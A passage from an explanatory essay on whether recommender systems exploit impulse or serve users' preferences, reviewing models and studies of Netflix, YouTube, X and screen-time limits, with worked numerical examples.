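- $p$, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

The impulsive self reacts faster. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts a visit's average value, including the part the impulsive self will control.

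A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ and gives the reflective self nothing. Adding the phases gives the user's expected welfare $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

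$$
\mathbb E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad
\mathbb E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}
$$

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that $\bar v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, so that the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. Now let the platform make its content more moreish and change nothing else:

| Moreishness $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
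|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.9, engagement nearly triples and welfare falls by 90%, although the user's preferences stay the same. At $p=0.95$, a visit would bring 19 unwanted items and a net loss of 9, so the user quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the platform can vary only moreishness. Engagement rises with $p$ for as long as the user is willing to visit at all, so the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare. In this example, that happens at $p=10/11$, with sessions of 15 items. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the user stopped visiting altogether.

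The company could not tell from session length alone whether users were better or worse off. Suppose sessions grow from five items to ten. Welfare doubles to 20 if the content has become more absorbing to the reflective self ($q=0.9$, $p=0$), but halves to 5 if the content has only become harder to put down ($q=0.8$, $p=5/6$).

Content that appeals to impulse is often better content too, so moreishness isn't always bad. If each item's value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v=3+p$, welfare in the example rises to a peak of about 11.5 when $p$ is near 0.55, then falls to zero near $p=0.94$, where engagement peaks. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold someone who needed only one short video. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content in their model isn't the best for the user, it is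 more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value.

They also show when maximising engagement is safe. If no content has a moreishness above $\alpha$, and the average value of all content stays within $\beta$ of some figure $v_0$, then the welfare lost by maximising engagement is at most

$$
2\beta\,\mathbb E[T_S]+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}
$$

where $T_S$ is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, $v_0=3$ and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 1.3 out of a welfare of roughly 10. Whether a particular feed is more like salad or more like chips is then an empirical matter, and the paper contains no measurements of $p$ or $q$ on a real platform.

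The model probably understates the harm platforms can do. It assumes that users forecast their sessions correctly and stay away when a visit isn't worth it, so their welfare never falls below zero. A user who believed that $p$ was 0.8 when it was 0.95 would expect to gain 6 but would stay for 24 items and lose 9. The model also leaves out habit, which might make it even harder to leave.

### Training the feed to behave

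A user might try to teach the algorithm what their reflective self prefers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how hard this would be. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, the impulsive self determines for how long, and the algorithm infers the user's type from their engagement history.

One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for five. An algorithm that maximises listening time will do better with calm music only if she turns the singer down more than three times in four. Each time she does, she gives up a song she likes now for a benefit that comes later. He proves that steering the algorithm this way is worthwhile only for users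 who look far enough ahead; the algorithm in effect trains the others to serve its objective.

Her task is harder if many other listeners really do want the singer, because the algorithm will start by assuming that she does too, and she has to work to set herself apart from them. Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, would greatly reduce the foresight she needs. Like the previous model, this is a mathematical result and is not based on an experiment with listeners.

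### How the conflict could grow

People ate too many potato chips long before recommender systems existed. Anyone who claims that AI worsens such conflicts between impulse and judgment has to say what has changed, and the evidence for the proposed changes is uneven.

AI has made the tempting option easier. A student who wanted someone else to write an essay once had to find a willing person and probably pay them, but now only needs to write a prompt. When an option gets easier, a weaker desire is enough to make someone take it. This is ordinary economic reasoning, and the teachers' reports are consistent with it. But AI also makes it easier to do things that people endorse, such as getting a difficult passage explained at midnight. The conflict grows only where the tempting option gets easier faster than the alternative does. Coursework is a likely case because part of its benefit is supposed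 to come from the effort, and making the work effortless would remove that benefit.

Companies may also get better at predicting when people are weak. Brown describes a leaked strategy document in which Facebook claimed it could work out when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". The document doesn't show that advertisers used this ability, or that unhappy teenagers click more.

The two-selves model suggests how much a platform could gain from such predictions. The model holds moreishness fixed, but suppose the same videos have a moreishness of 0.5 for a rested user and 0.9 for a tired one. A platform that sent its notifications on evenings when the user was tired would get sessions of 14 items instead of 6, and the user's gain from each visit would fall from 9 to 1. Neither the content nor the user's considered preferences would have changed. The reflective self has some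 protection because it decides whether to open the app, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded in another site or a friend's message bypasses that decision.

People may also get less practice in resisting. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines. It's Cognitive Surrender* warns that "the muscle of sustained thought weakens through disuse". In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) expect that people will make fewer decisions of their own when assistants anticipate what they are about to do. Schuster and Lazar treat the wise use of attention as a moral skill, and skills often fade without use. If this happened, a student could still want to learn as much as ever but be less able to act on that desire, having lost a capacity rather than changed preferences.

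This is only argument so far, since none of these writers tested people's self-control before and after they used AI. AI could also have the opposite effect. Schiller and colleagues observe that someone who asks an assistant for the address of the next meeting doesn't have to open an inbox full of distractions to find it.

Finally, people who give in put pressure on those who haven't. *An immediate danger from AI* raises this possibility when it describes students who think most of their peers are cheating. Invented numbers show how the pressure could work. Suppose a student values learning at 5 points, which they get only by doing their own work. A grade in line with the rest of the class is worth 10. A student who uses AI in an honest class gets a better grade, worth 14, and one who works honestly in a class of AI users gets a worse grade, worth 4.

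| | Most classmates do their own work | Most classmates use AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student does their own work | 15 | 9 |
| Student uses AI | 14 | 10 |

The student does best by doing what the rest of the class does, whether that is working honestly or cheating. If enough classmates start cheating, everyone drops from 15 points to 10, though nobody's preferences have changed. Each student would be better off under a ban on cheating that bound the whole class, and might vote for one while continuing to cheat.

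These numbers also offer a way to distinguish between the two readings of the student. Without the 5 points for learning, using AI is the better choice whatever the others do. The student then gets 10 whether the class is honest or cheats, and a ban would only reduce the student's free time. So a teacher might find out whether students care about learning by asking how they would vote on a ban that the university could enforce. The answers would be imperfect evidence, since a student who cares only about grades might also support a ban if they expected to do better than their classmates without AI.

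### The charge of paternalism

One objection is that adults may spend their evenings as they like. If people click on gossip and ask for ready-made essays, engineers and professors have no right to decide that they really want something else. A company that withheld what its users asked for to serve their deeper selves would be claiming a remarkable power over them.

Whether a feed is paternalistic when it overrides a user's impulse depends largely on whose standard it applies. Lecture notes on alignment from Stanford University discuss when paternalism is appropriate and give two examples: a person's wiser self deciding for the less wise one, and parents deciding for their children. Only the parents substitute their own judgement for someone else's. A guest who asks the host to move the chips is using their own authority over what they eat. Similarly, a user who asks a feed for less clickbait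 is using their own authority over what they see, so a feed that complies has their permission to override the impulse to click.

This reply covers the tempted student but not the indifferent one, who has given no such permission. A perfectionist who wants that student to learn anyway has to defend paternalism openly or find another reason. One fairly good reason in this case is that other people rely on a degree to show what its holder can do, and honest students lose out when it stops doing so. But that reason is about protecting third parties, so it wouldn't justify hiding celebrity gossip from someone who enjoys it.

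Another answer is that the platform is already choosing, since something has to come first in the feed. Ranking by clicks favours the impulsive self, as another ranking would favour the reflective one. That is a good reason to reconsider the default, but it doesn't justify taking options away, which Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend either. Their sensible host keeps some chips in the house, and they note that some people find it hard to stop eating nuts while others have no trouble. Removing the nuts to protect the first group would deprive the second for no benefit. The charge of paternalism is hardest to answer when designers infer users' deeper wishes from a theory of human weakness without asking them.

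### Whether there is a true self to serve

A more basic objection is that nothing settles which of a person's conflicting wants is really their own. The professor concedes that there is no set of "true values" in a student's head to inspect. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the reflective self's point of view, but acknowledge that one could instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences.

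The result depends heavily on this assumption. Items in the model also have a value to the impulsive self, which the measure of welfare leaves out. At $p=0.9$ in the table of sessions, the nine unwanted items reduce the user's welfare by 9 points. If each also gave the impulsive self a pleasure worth 1.2 points, and welfare included that pleasure, the nine items would produce a net gain of 1.8. The user would then be better off with the moreish feed than with the one that has no pull on impulse, which reverses the verdict even though the user's behaviour is the same.

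Second-order desires have the same problem, because people can pick those up from others too. A man may want to want to work late only because his father did. Brown discusses critics, including Nietzsche, who hold that people create themselves rather than discover deepest desires already within them. Brown partly agrees, since his unhappy lawyer might form the wish to paint only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. But he replies that people who create themselves still need to know what they are like, such as whose company they enjoy and what challenges suit them, and that they can be wrong about these things. It would be odd to make oneself suited to a life one naturally avoids.

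The objection also weakens a defense of the platforms. If there is no fact about which self is the true one, a company can't defend a ranking based on clicks by saying that it gives people what they really want. The company has strengthened one side of a conflict within the user, and it needs another reason for choosing that side.

One can look for signs of conflict without settling what the self is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they meant to spend and comparing it with how much they did spend. A platform could also check whether users leave as soon as they are reminded to take a break, and whether they choose to turn such reminders on. In a screen-time experiment that Brown cites, most participants chose to set limits on themselves. If someone spends a lazy evening on gossip, shows none of these signs and is content the next morning, they have probably lost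 nothing by their own standards.

Such tests still favor the reflective self, because people answer surveys and change their settings in reflective moments. If a woman sets a limit on Sunday and resents it on Tuesday, her two judgments conflict, and the first isn't more her own just because it came first. But if she is free to drop the limit every Sunday and keeps renewing it for three months, even after resenting it a dozen times, it becomes hard to argue that the limit is imposed on her.

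## The view that recommenders mostly reveal and serve existing preferences

A third view gives recommenders a smaller role, which is mostly to find things that suit the tastes people bring to a platform. Its supporters accept that feeds carry harmful material and that some people consume a lot of it, but they think critics should ask why people want it and who supplies it, since many would find it without a recommender's help.

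### Too much to choose from

Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, so a subscriber who considered each one for ten seconds would need more than 19 hours. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the choices of two million subscribers to estimate what the recommender adds. They predict that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone. With random recommendations it would fall by 16%, so most engagement would remain.

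They then compared someone to whom the system had recommended a title with an average subscriber who hadn't seen it recommended. The first is far more likely to watch it. About 51% of the difference exists because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch, and another 42% because a recommendation affects those people more than it affects others. Only 7% is the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone.

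Suppose that one in a thousand average subscribers would watch a title unprompted. Recommending it to them triples that to three. On the study's percentages, about 16 in a thousand well-chosen subscribers would watch it unprompted, and about 30 would if Netflix recommended it. The recommendation nearly doubles viewing among these subscribers, but they were already much more likely than average to watch it.

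Better recommendations can also lead people to less popular titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender from the start of the test, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

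Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little evidence of a better match. Suppose 30 of 100 subscribers would enjoy a certain Danish drama more than anything else, but the system can identify only 10 of them. It shows the other 20 a hit, and those who dislike the hit watch nothing. A system that identifies 20 of the 30 gains viewers for the drama without changing anyone's taste.

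But that explanation assumes fixed tastes, so the results can't show that tastes stayed fixed. A recommender that led people to like Danish drama could produce the same figures. Netflix also employed or paid everyone on both teams, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say exactly how much the recommendations are worth to viewers.

There is some similar evidence from social media. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, in which bots that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks than bots that followed them.

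### Learning about oneself from a feed

People relied on recommendations long before computers made them. Brown points out that we stay in neighbourhoods that guidebooks favour and choose careers because friends or relatives think we would do well as lawyers or mechanics. Critics and advertisers shape our tastes too. Brown calls us "recommended selves", people partly shaped by other people's suggestions. If he is right, recommender systems can't spoil preferences that were free from outside influence, because nobody has such preferences.

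Such suggestions can also help people learn about themselves. Brown imagines a mother asking her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. He argues that a feed can prompt the same kind of reflection, and gives the real example of the BBC journalist Ellie House. Netflix recommended her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". According to Brown, these recommendations helped her realise she was bisexual.

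The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" in this way. If a wristband inferred its wearer's mood from tone of voice, he argues, it would be odd for the wearer to rely on its reading to say that he is angry. The inference is based on what is true of other people, but what a person believes, wants and intends is up to that person.

Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question, and that she answered it without deferring to anything. He also thinks people can reasonably learn about themselves from others like them, as when someone deciding whether to have a child asks how parents with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood.

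He worries more about a different problem. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her relatives. But the platform may have chosen those posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she doesn't have.

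So Brown argues that recommendations must be explainable if they are to help users understand themselves. "People like you watched this" isn't enough, because Farah needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her postcode. Engineers can't yet give intuitive explanations for the most complex recommenders. More user control wouldn't necessarily help either. If Spotify played only what House requested, she would probably never have come across the playlist.

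The condition matters more for some uses than for others. A badly targeted playlist can still lead a listener to ask a good question, as long as the listener looks elsewhere for the answer. Farah went wrong by treating her feed as evidence about herself without knowing how the platform had produced it.

### Bots that copy real viewers

To find out whether a recommender pushes people towards something, researchers need to know what those people would have watched without the recommender. Studies of real viewers record what they chose but not what else the platform offered, while studies using bots that follow every recommendation show what the platform offers but have no real viewer for comparison. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods to study political videos.

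1. **Choose the viewers.** The researchers started with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. Only about 1% of all the histories were of the far-right type, so they deliberately oversampled it.
2. **Copy one viewer.** Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. YouTube then had the same record for all four.
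3. **Separate the bots.** One bot, the control, went on to the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always played the top video in the sidebar. The third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the fourth from the first 15 on the homepage.
4. **Compare them.** The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. They subtracted the score of each recommendation-following bot from that of the control. A positive gap meant that the person had watched more partisan videos than the recommender supplied.

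With repeats, this produced 1,304 runs of 120 videos each. The gap was positive under all three rules. After allowing for earlier viewing, it was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It didn't change as the bots watched more, so there was no sign of a gradual move toward extremism. A test with far-left histories gave similar results.

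A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within roughly 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always been a centrist, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

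Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. But the bots chose recommended videos without regard to content, unlike people. A sidebar with 29 calm videos and one lurid one is moderate on average, but a susceptible viewer may click the lurid one. The control bot's viewing also isn't a pure measure of preference, because the real person whose viewing it copied may have found some of those videos through recommendations.

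The result also reflects YouTube as it was in early 2023, when the researchers ran the bots. Four years earlier, YouTube had changed its algorithm in a way that, by its own account, cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Nobody can rerun the test on the older version. The viewing histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

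Later evidence is more mixed. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports structural asymmetries in YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Its bots had no viewing history, so the study covers what YouTube offers a newcomer and can't separate the recommender's influence from a real viewer's tastes. According to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), TikTok users have reported that the "Not Interested" feature is ineffective at stopping the feed from recommending more of the same. Those are users' impressions, though, and the YouTube bots changed what they watched instead of using such a feature.

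*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. Researchers have also run experiments that change real people's feeds, and several have found no effect on political attitudes.

### What people say they prefer

People would presumably want recommenders that serve them well. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll of Americans in which 46% preferred a chronological feed, which shows posts in order of time, and 26% preferred an algorithmic one. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred the algorithmic feed and 38% the chronological one.

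The overall figures fit poorly with the view that recommenders give people what they want. The split by use seems to support it, because the people who use algorithmic feeds most also like them most. But that split has at least two possible explanations. People who like the feeds may spend more time on them, or people who spend a lot of time on them may come to like them. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on what appears to be the same poll, favours the second, suggesting that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

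Age complicates both explanations, since heavy users may like algorithmic feeds partly because they are young. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,156 American adults and found that 51% of those under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. The younger group also used social media more heavily, with 43% spending at least five hours a day on it, compared with 13% of older adults.

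Between March 2023 and January 2025, the share of under-30s who preferred algorithmic feeds rose from 38% to 51%, and the share spending five hours or more a day rose from 32% to 43%. Either growing habituation or better feeds would produce that pattern. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When an earlier YouGov poll asked people to rate each type of feed separately, 76% called chronological display a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic display, so many people must have approved of both.

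A one-time poll can't show whether people liked a feed before they began using it or only afterward, and the feed they say they prefer may not serve them best.

### Where the preferences came from

Suppose two women have watched the same hundred crime dramas on Netflix. The first has loved the genre since childhood. The second watched her first crime drama three years ago because Netflix put it at the top of her screen, and she grew to like the genre. Netflix now recommends another crime drama to each of them, and both enjoy it. The recommendation matches their tastes equally well, but earlier recommendations helped create the second woman's taste.

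This is a serious problem for the Netflix studies. Zielnicki and colleagues use people's past viewing to estimate what they are inclined to watch, and Aridor and colleagues say that about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations. The 51% of the difference that seems to reflect existing inclinations may therefore include the effects of past recommendations. Economists have long struggled to tell whether past choices cause later ones or whether a lasting taste explains both. The Netflix model tracks how preferences develop but does not separate these two explanations.

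The YouTube audit has the same gap. It tested whether recommendations were more partisan than what a person was already watching, but didn't examine how that person came to watch such videos. Its bots can't acquire tastes, so it couldn't show whether watching sixty far-right videos changes what a person wants to watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues themselves describe a complex feedback loop between preferences and platform design.

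One reply is that this objection would discredit every preference. A man who loves opera because his father played it at home got his taste from exposure, but few people would call it any less his own. Critics of recommenders therefore have to explain why a feed's influence is worse than a father's. They might point out that a father can give his reasons, or that he isn't adjusting his choices to keep his son listening. But the reply shows only that influence isn't bad in itself, while the third view needs evidence that recommenders have little influence.

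Better support comes from studies, cited by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, that followed real viewers for many months. On average, people's viewing of radical videos on YouTube didn't increase over time or during a session, and it closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web. If YouTube were steadily creating a taste for extremism, one would expect that taste to grow with exposure. When the right-wing social network Parler shut down, its users replaced its conspiratorial content with similar material from other sources.

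This evidence isn't conclusive. Someone who acquired a taste for far-right videos on YouTube might then seek out far-right websites, which would also make the two kinds of viewing match. An average could hide a few converts among many people who lost interest, and some viewers may have changed before the studies began. The method also works best for tastes that people can satisfy elsewhere. Researchers can compare an interest in far-right news with the websites people visit on their own, but a taste for endless short videos has no obvious equivalent outside the apps that provide them.

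## Whether engagement measures what people value

Whether recommenders serve people or exploit their weaknesses depends largely on how much people endorse what they click on. Click records can't show that, so researchers have asked users about individual posts, compared feeds with users' general values, and offered people a way to restrict their own use.

### Asking about each post

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the ranking on Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed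 together in random order.

Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but perhaps only because people choose to follow emotional accounts. The chronological tweets control for this because they already reflect whom people follow, so any extra emotional content in the ranked feed comes from the ranking.

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, because a defender of the ranking could still say that people want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no other way to ask for them. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied.

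| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more often hostile towards the author's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

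Milli and colleagues expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of the other three emotions in the survey, including anger.

These results give some support to both views of recommenders. Across all tweets, users preferred the ranking's choices only slightly, which is a weak result for a system built to find what they like. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

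The users' answers are also an imperfect measure of what they value. Someone may turn down an angry tweet because they think nobody should read it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the posts that draw engagement from those they thought an ideal feed should favour, but their choices partly reflected concern about what other people should see. The users in the Twitter audit were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and answering questions about twenty tweets is different from scrolling past them. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

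Whether people say they enjoyed a post is also an incomplete measure of what they value. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they would like to want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service.

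### Comparing a feed with its users' values

People can also have general aims that questions about a single tweet would not reveal. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared such aims with what X promotes. In September and October 2024, the study recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the national mix of ethnicity, gender and party. Each user stated their values and installed a browser extension that captured their ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they had chosen.

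The list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for guiding aims that people in all societies would recognise. The current version has 19, arranged in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. They fall into four groups:

- *Self-transcendence* includes caring for others, equality and protecting nature.
- *Conservation* includes tradition, security and following rules.
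- *Self-enhancement* includes achievement and power.
- *Openness to change* includes independence and excitement.

People often disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each. Everyone who saw a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for others, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they split over humility. The researchers therefore trained a language model on the ratings and adjusted it to each person using a few of that person's own answers. The model predicted a person's ratings considerably better than other people's ratings did. The later study used this method to score posts on X.

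To measure amplification, the researchers estimated how each value expressed in posts from accounts a user followed affected a post's chance of promotion to the For You feed. Because the 19 values overlap, the researchers first combined them into four composite scores that kept 90% of the variation. The ranking boosted posts expressing conservation values the most and penalized posts expressing self-transcendence the most. Among individual values, following rules had the largest boost and caring had the largest penalty.

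The final step compared these results with each user's own priorities, using a rank correlation. This is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For a list of $n$ values without ties, it is

$$
\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

where $d$ is the difference between a value's places on the two lists. Take just four values. The ranking on X favoured them in the order rule-following, tradition, nature, caring. Suppose a woman puts caring first and then agrees with that order: rule-following, tradition, nature. Caring is three places away and each of the others one, so the squared differences add up to 12 and the correlation is $1-72/60=-0.2$. She and the ranking disagree only about where caring belongs.

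The average correlation between users' values and what the ranking amplified was −0.15, a little weaker than hers. The same calculation for other comparisons gave very different results:

| Users' values compared with those of… | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
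| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts whose posts fitted their values, and the ranking then favoured the posts that fitted less well. The feed as a whole may still have suited users' values, because the ranked posts came from accounts that suited them to begin with. The study also leaves out posts in the For You feed from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a different test on the same platform, re-ranked users' feeds by values they chose and found no correlation between the new order and the order by engagement.

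Users didn't seem to notice the mismatch. When asked what they thought the ranking amplified, both parties gave answers that were closer to their own values than the measured amplification was. This is another reason to be cautious about polls in which people say they like an algorithmic feed.

### Replies and the proposed loop

In the study, people's likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, fitted their values fairly well. Only replies fitted poorly, and they ran slightly against people's values on average only among Democrats. Some accounts of the study have overstated what it found about users. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from the university where much of the work took place, reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is contrary to the paper's figures.

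Replies may still have had a large effect on the feed. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, a 2% chance of a reply raises a post's score as much as a 54% chance of a like.

Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a feedback loop. A user replies to a post they object to. The ranking then predicts that the user will reply to similar posts and shows them more, and the user replies again. The loop would explain how people who mostly like and repost things they agree with could end up with a feed that favours things they disagree with.

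But the researchers measured only correlations. They didn't change the weight on replies or follow users through several rounds of the loop, and they say the loop needs a causal test. Their evidence about replies is also limited. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded from 149 people, only 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, and the negative figure for Democrats comes from only some of those. A reply could also be friendly even when the post expresses values that the person ranks low.

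The difference between the parties is better established, since a preregistered replication found it again. In that sample, the correlation between users' values and amplification was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The loop could explain this if Democrats quarrel more with posts they dislike. A simpler explanation is that the posts with the most engagement across X fit Republicans' values better. A ranking that favoured popular posts would then suit Republicans better even if Democrats never quarrelled with posts they dislike.

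X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026), and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* also found no formal response. But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote on August 18, 2026 that the ranking used to favour replies and no longer does. He called the reply predictor the largest reason people saw "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger to get a response. He said X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. Bier gave no data, but his account supports the part of the loop in which angry replies lead to more provocative posts.

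### Limits that people set on themselves

Survey answers commit people to nothing, so a sceptic can say that users merely want to sound high-minded. That explanation is less plausible when people choose to restrict their own use. In a randomised experiment in 2020, reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave people a way to do this.

About 2,000 American adults, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, installed an app on their Android phones that recorded screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up about two and a half hours of the average participant's day. A randomly chosen 60% could also set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and when time ran out the phone closed the app. Some people could override the limit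 at once, others only after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and others not at all.

Although nobody paid participants to set limits, 89% of those who had the option set one below their earlier use at some point, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Participants with the option used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less a day than those without it. About half of that time went to other apps on their phones. When Allcott and colleagues offered participants cash to give up the limit-setting feature for three weeks, they wanted at least $4.20 on average.

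Economists call this a self-control problem, in which people do more of something than they would have chosen in advance. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues describes the same kind of conflict, between an impulsive self and a reflective one. The model assumes that people forecast their own use correctly. That assumption is nearly correct, since participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 4%.

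The researchers separately assigned a second treatment at random to test for habit. For three weeks, a quarter of the participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Habit makes the long-run effect of self-control problems larger than the 22 minutes that limits saved. In the researchers' model, each person has a stock of habit $s$, which builds up with use $x$ and fades over time:

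$$
s_{t+1}=\rho(s_t+x_t)
$$

Here $\rho$ is the share that carries over from one three-week period to the next, and each extra unit of habit raises use by $\lambda$. The results allow a rough estimate of both. The fall from 56 minutes to 19 gives $\lambda\rho=19/56\approx0.34$, and the fall from 19 to 12 then gives $\rho\approx12/19-0.34\approx0.29$. If a person permanently avoids 22 minutes of use a day, their habit weakens too, and in the long run their use falls by

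$$
\frac{22}{1-\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)}\approx\frac{22}{1-0.48}\approx 42\ \text{minutes}
$$

Using the full data, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is a prediction, because the experiment didn't permanently remove anyone's self-control problems. It assumes that demand follows a straight line and that the limits fully removed those problems while in place. If the limits removed only part of them, the true figure would be higher.

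Individual participants also differ widely from the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Many people's behaviour may therefore be a fair guide to what they want, even if it is a bad guide for others who spend just as long on the same apps.

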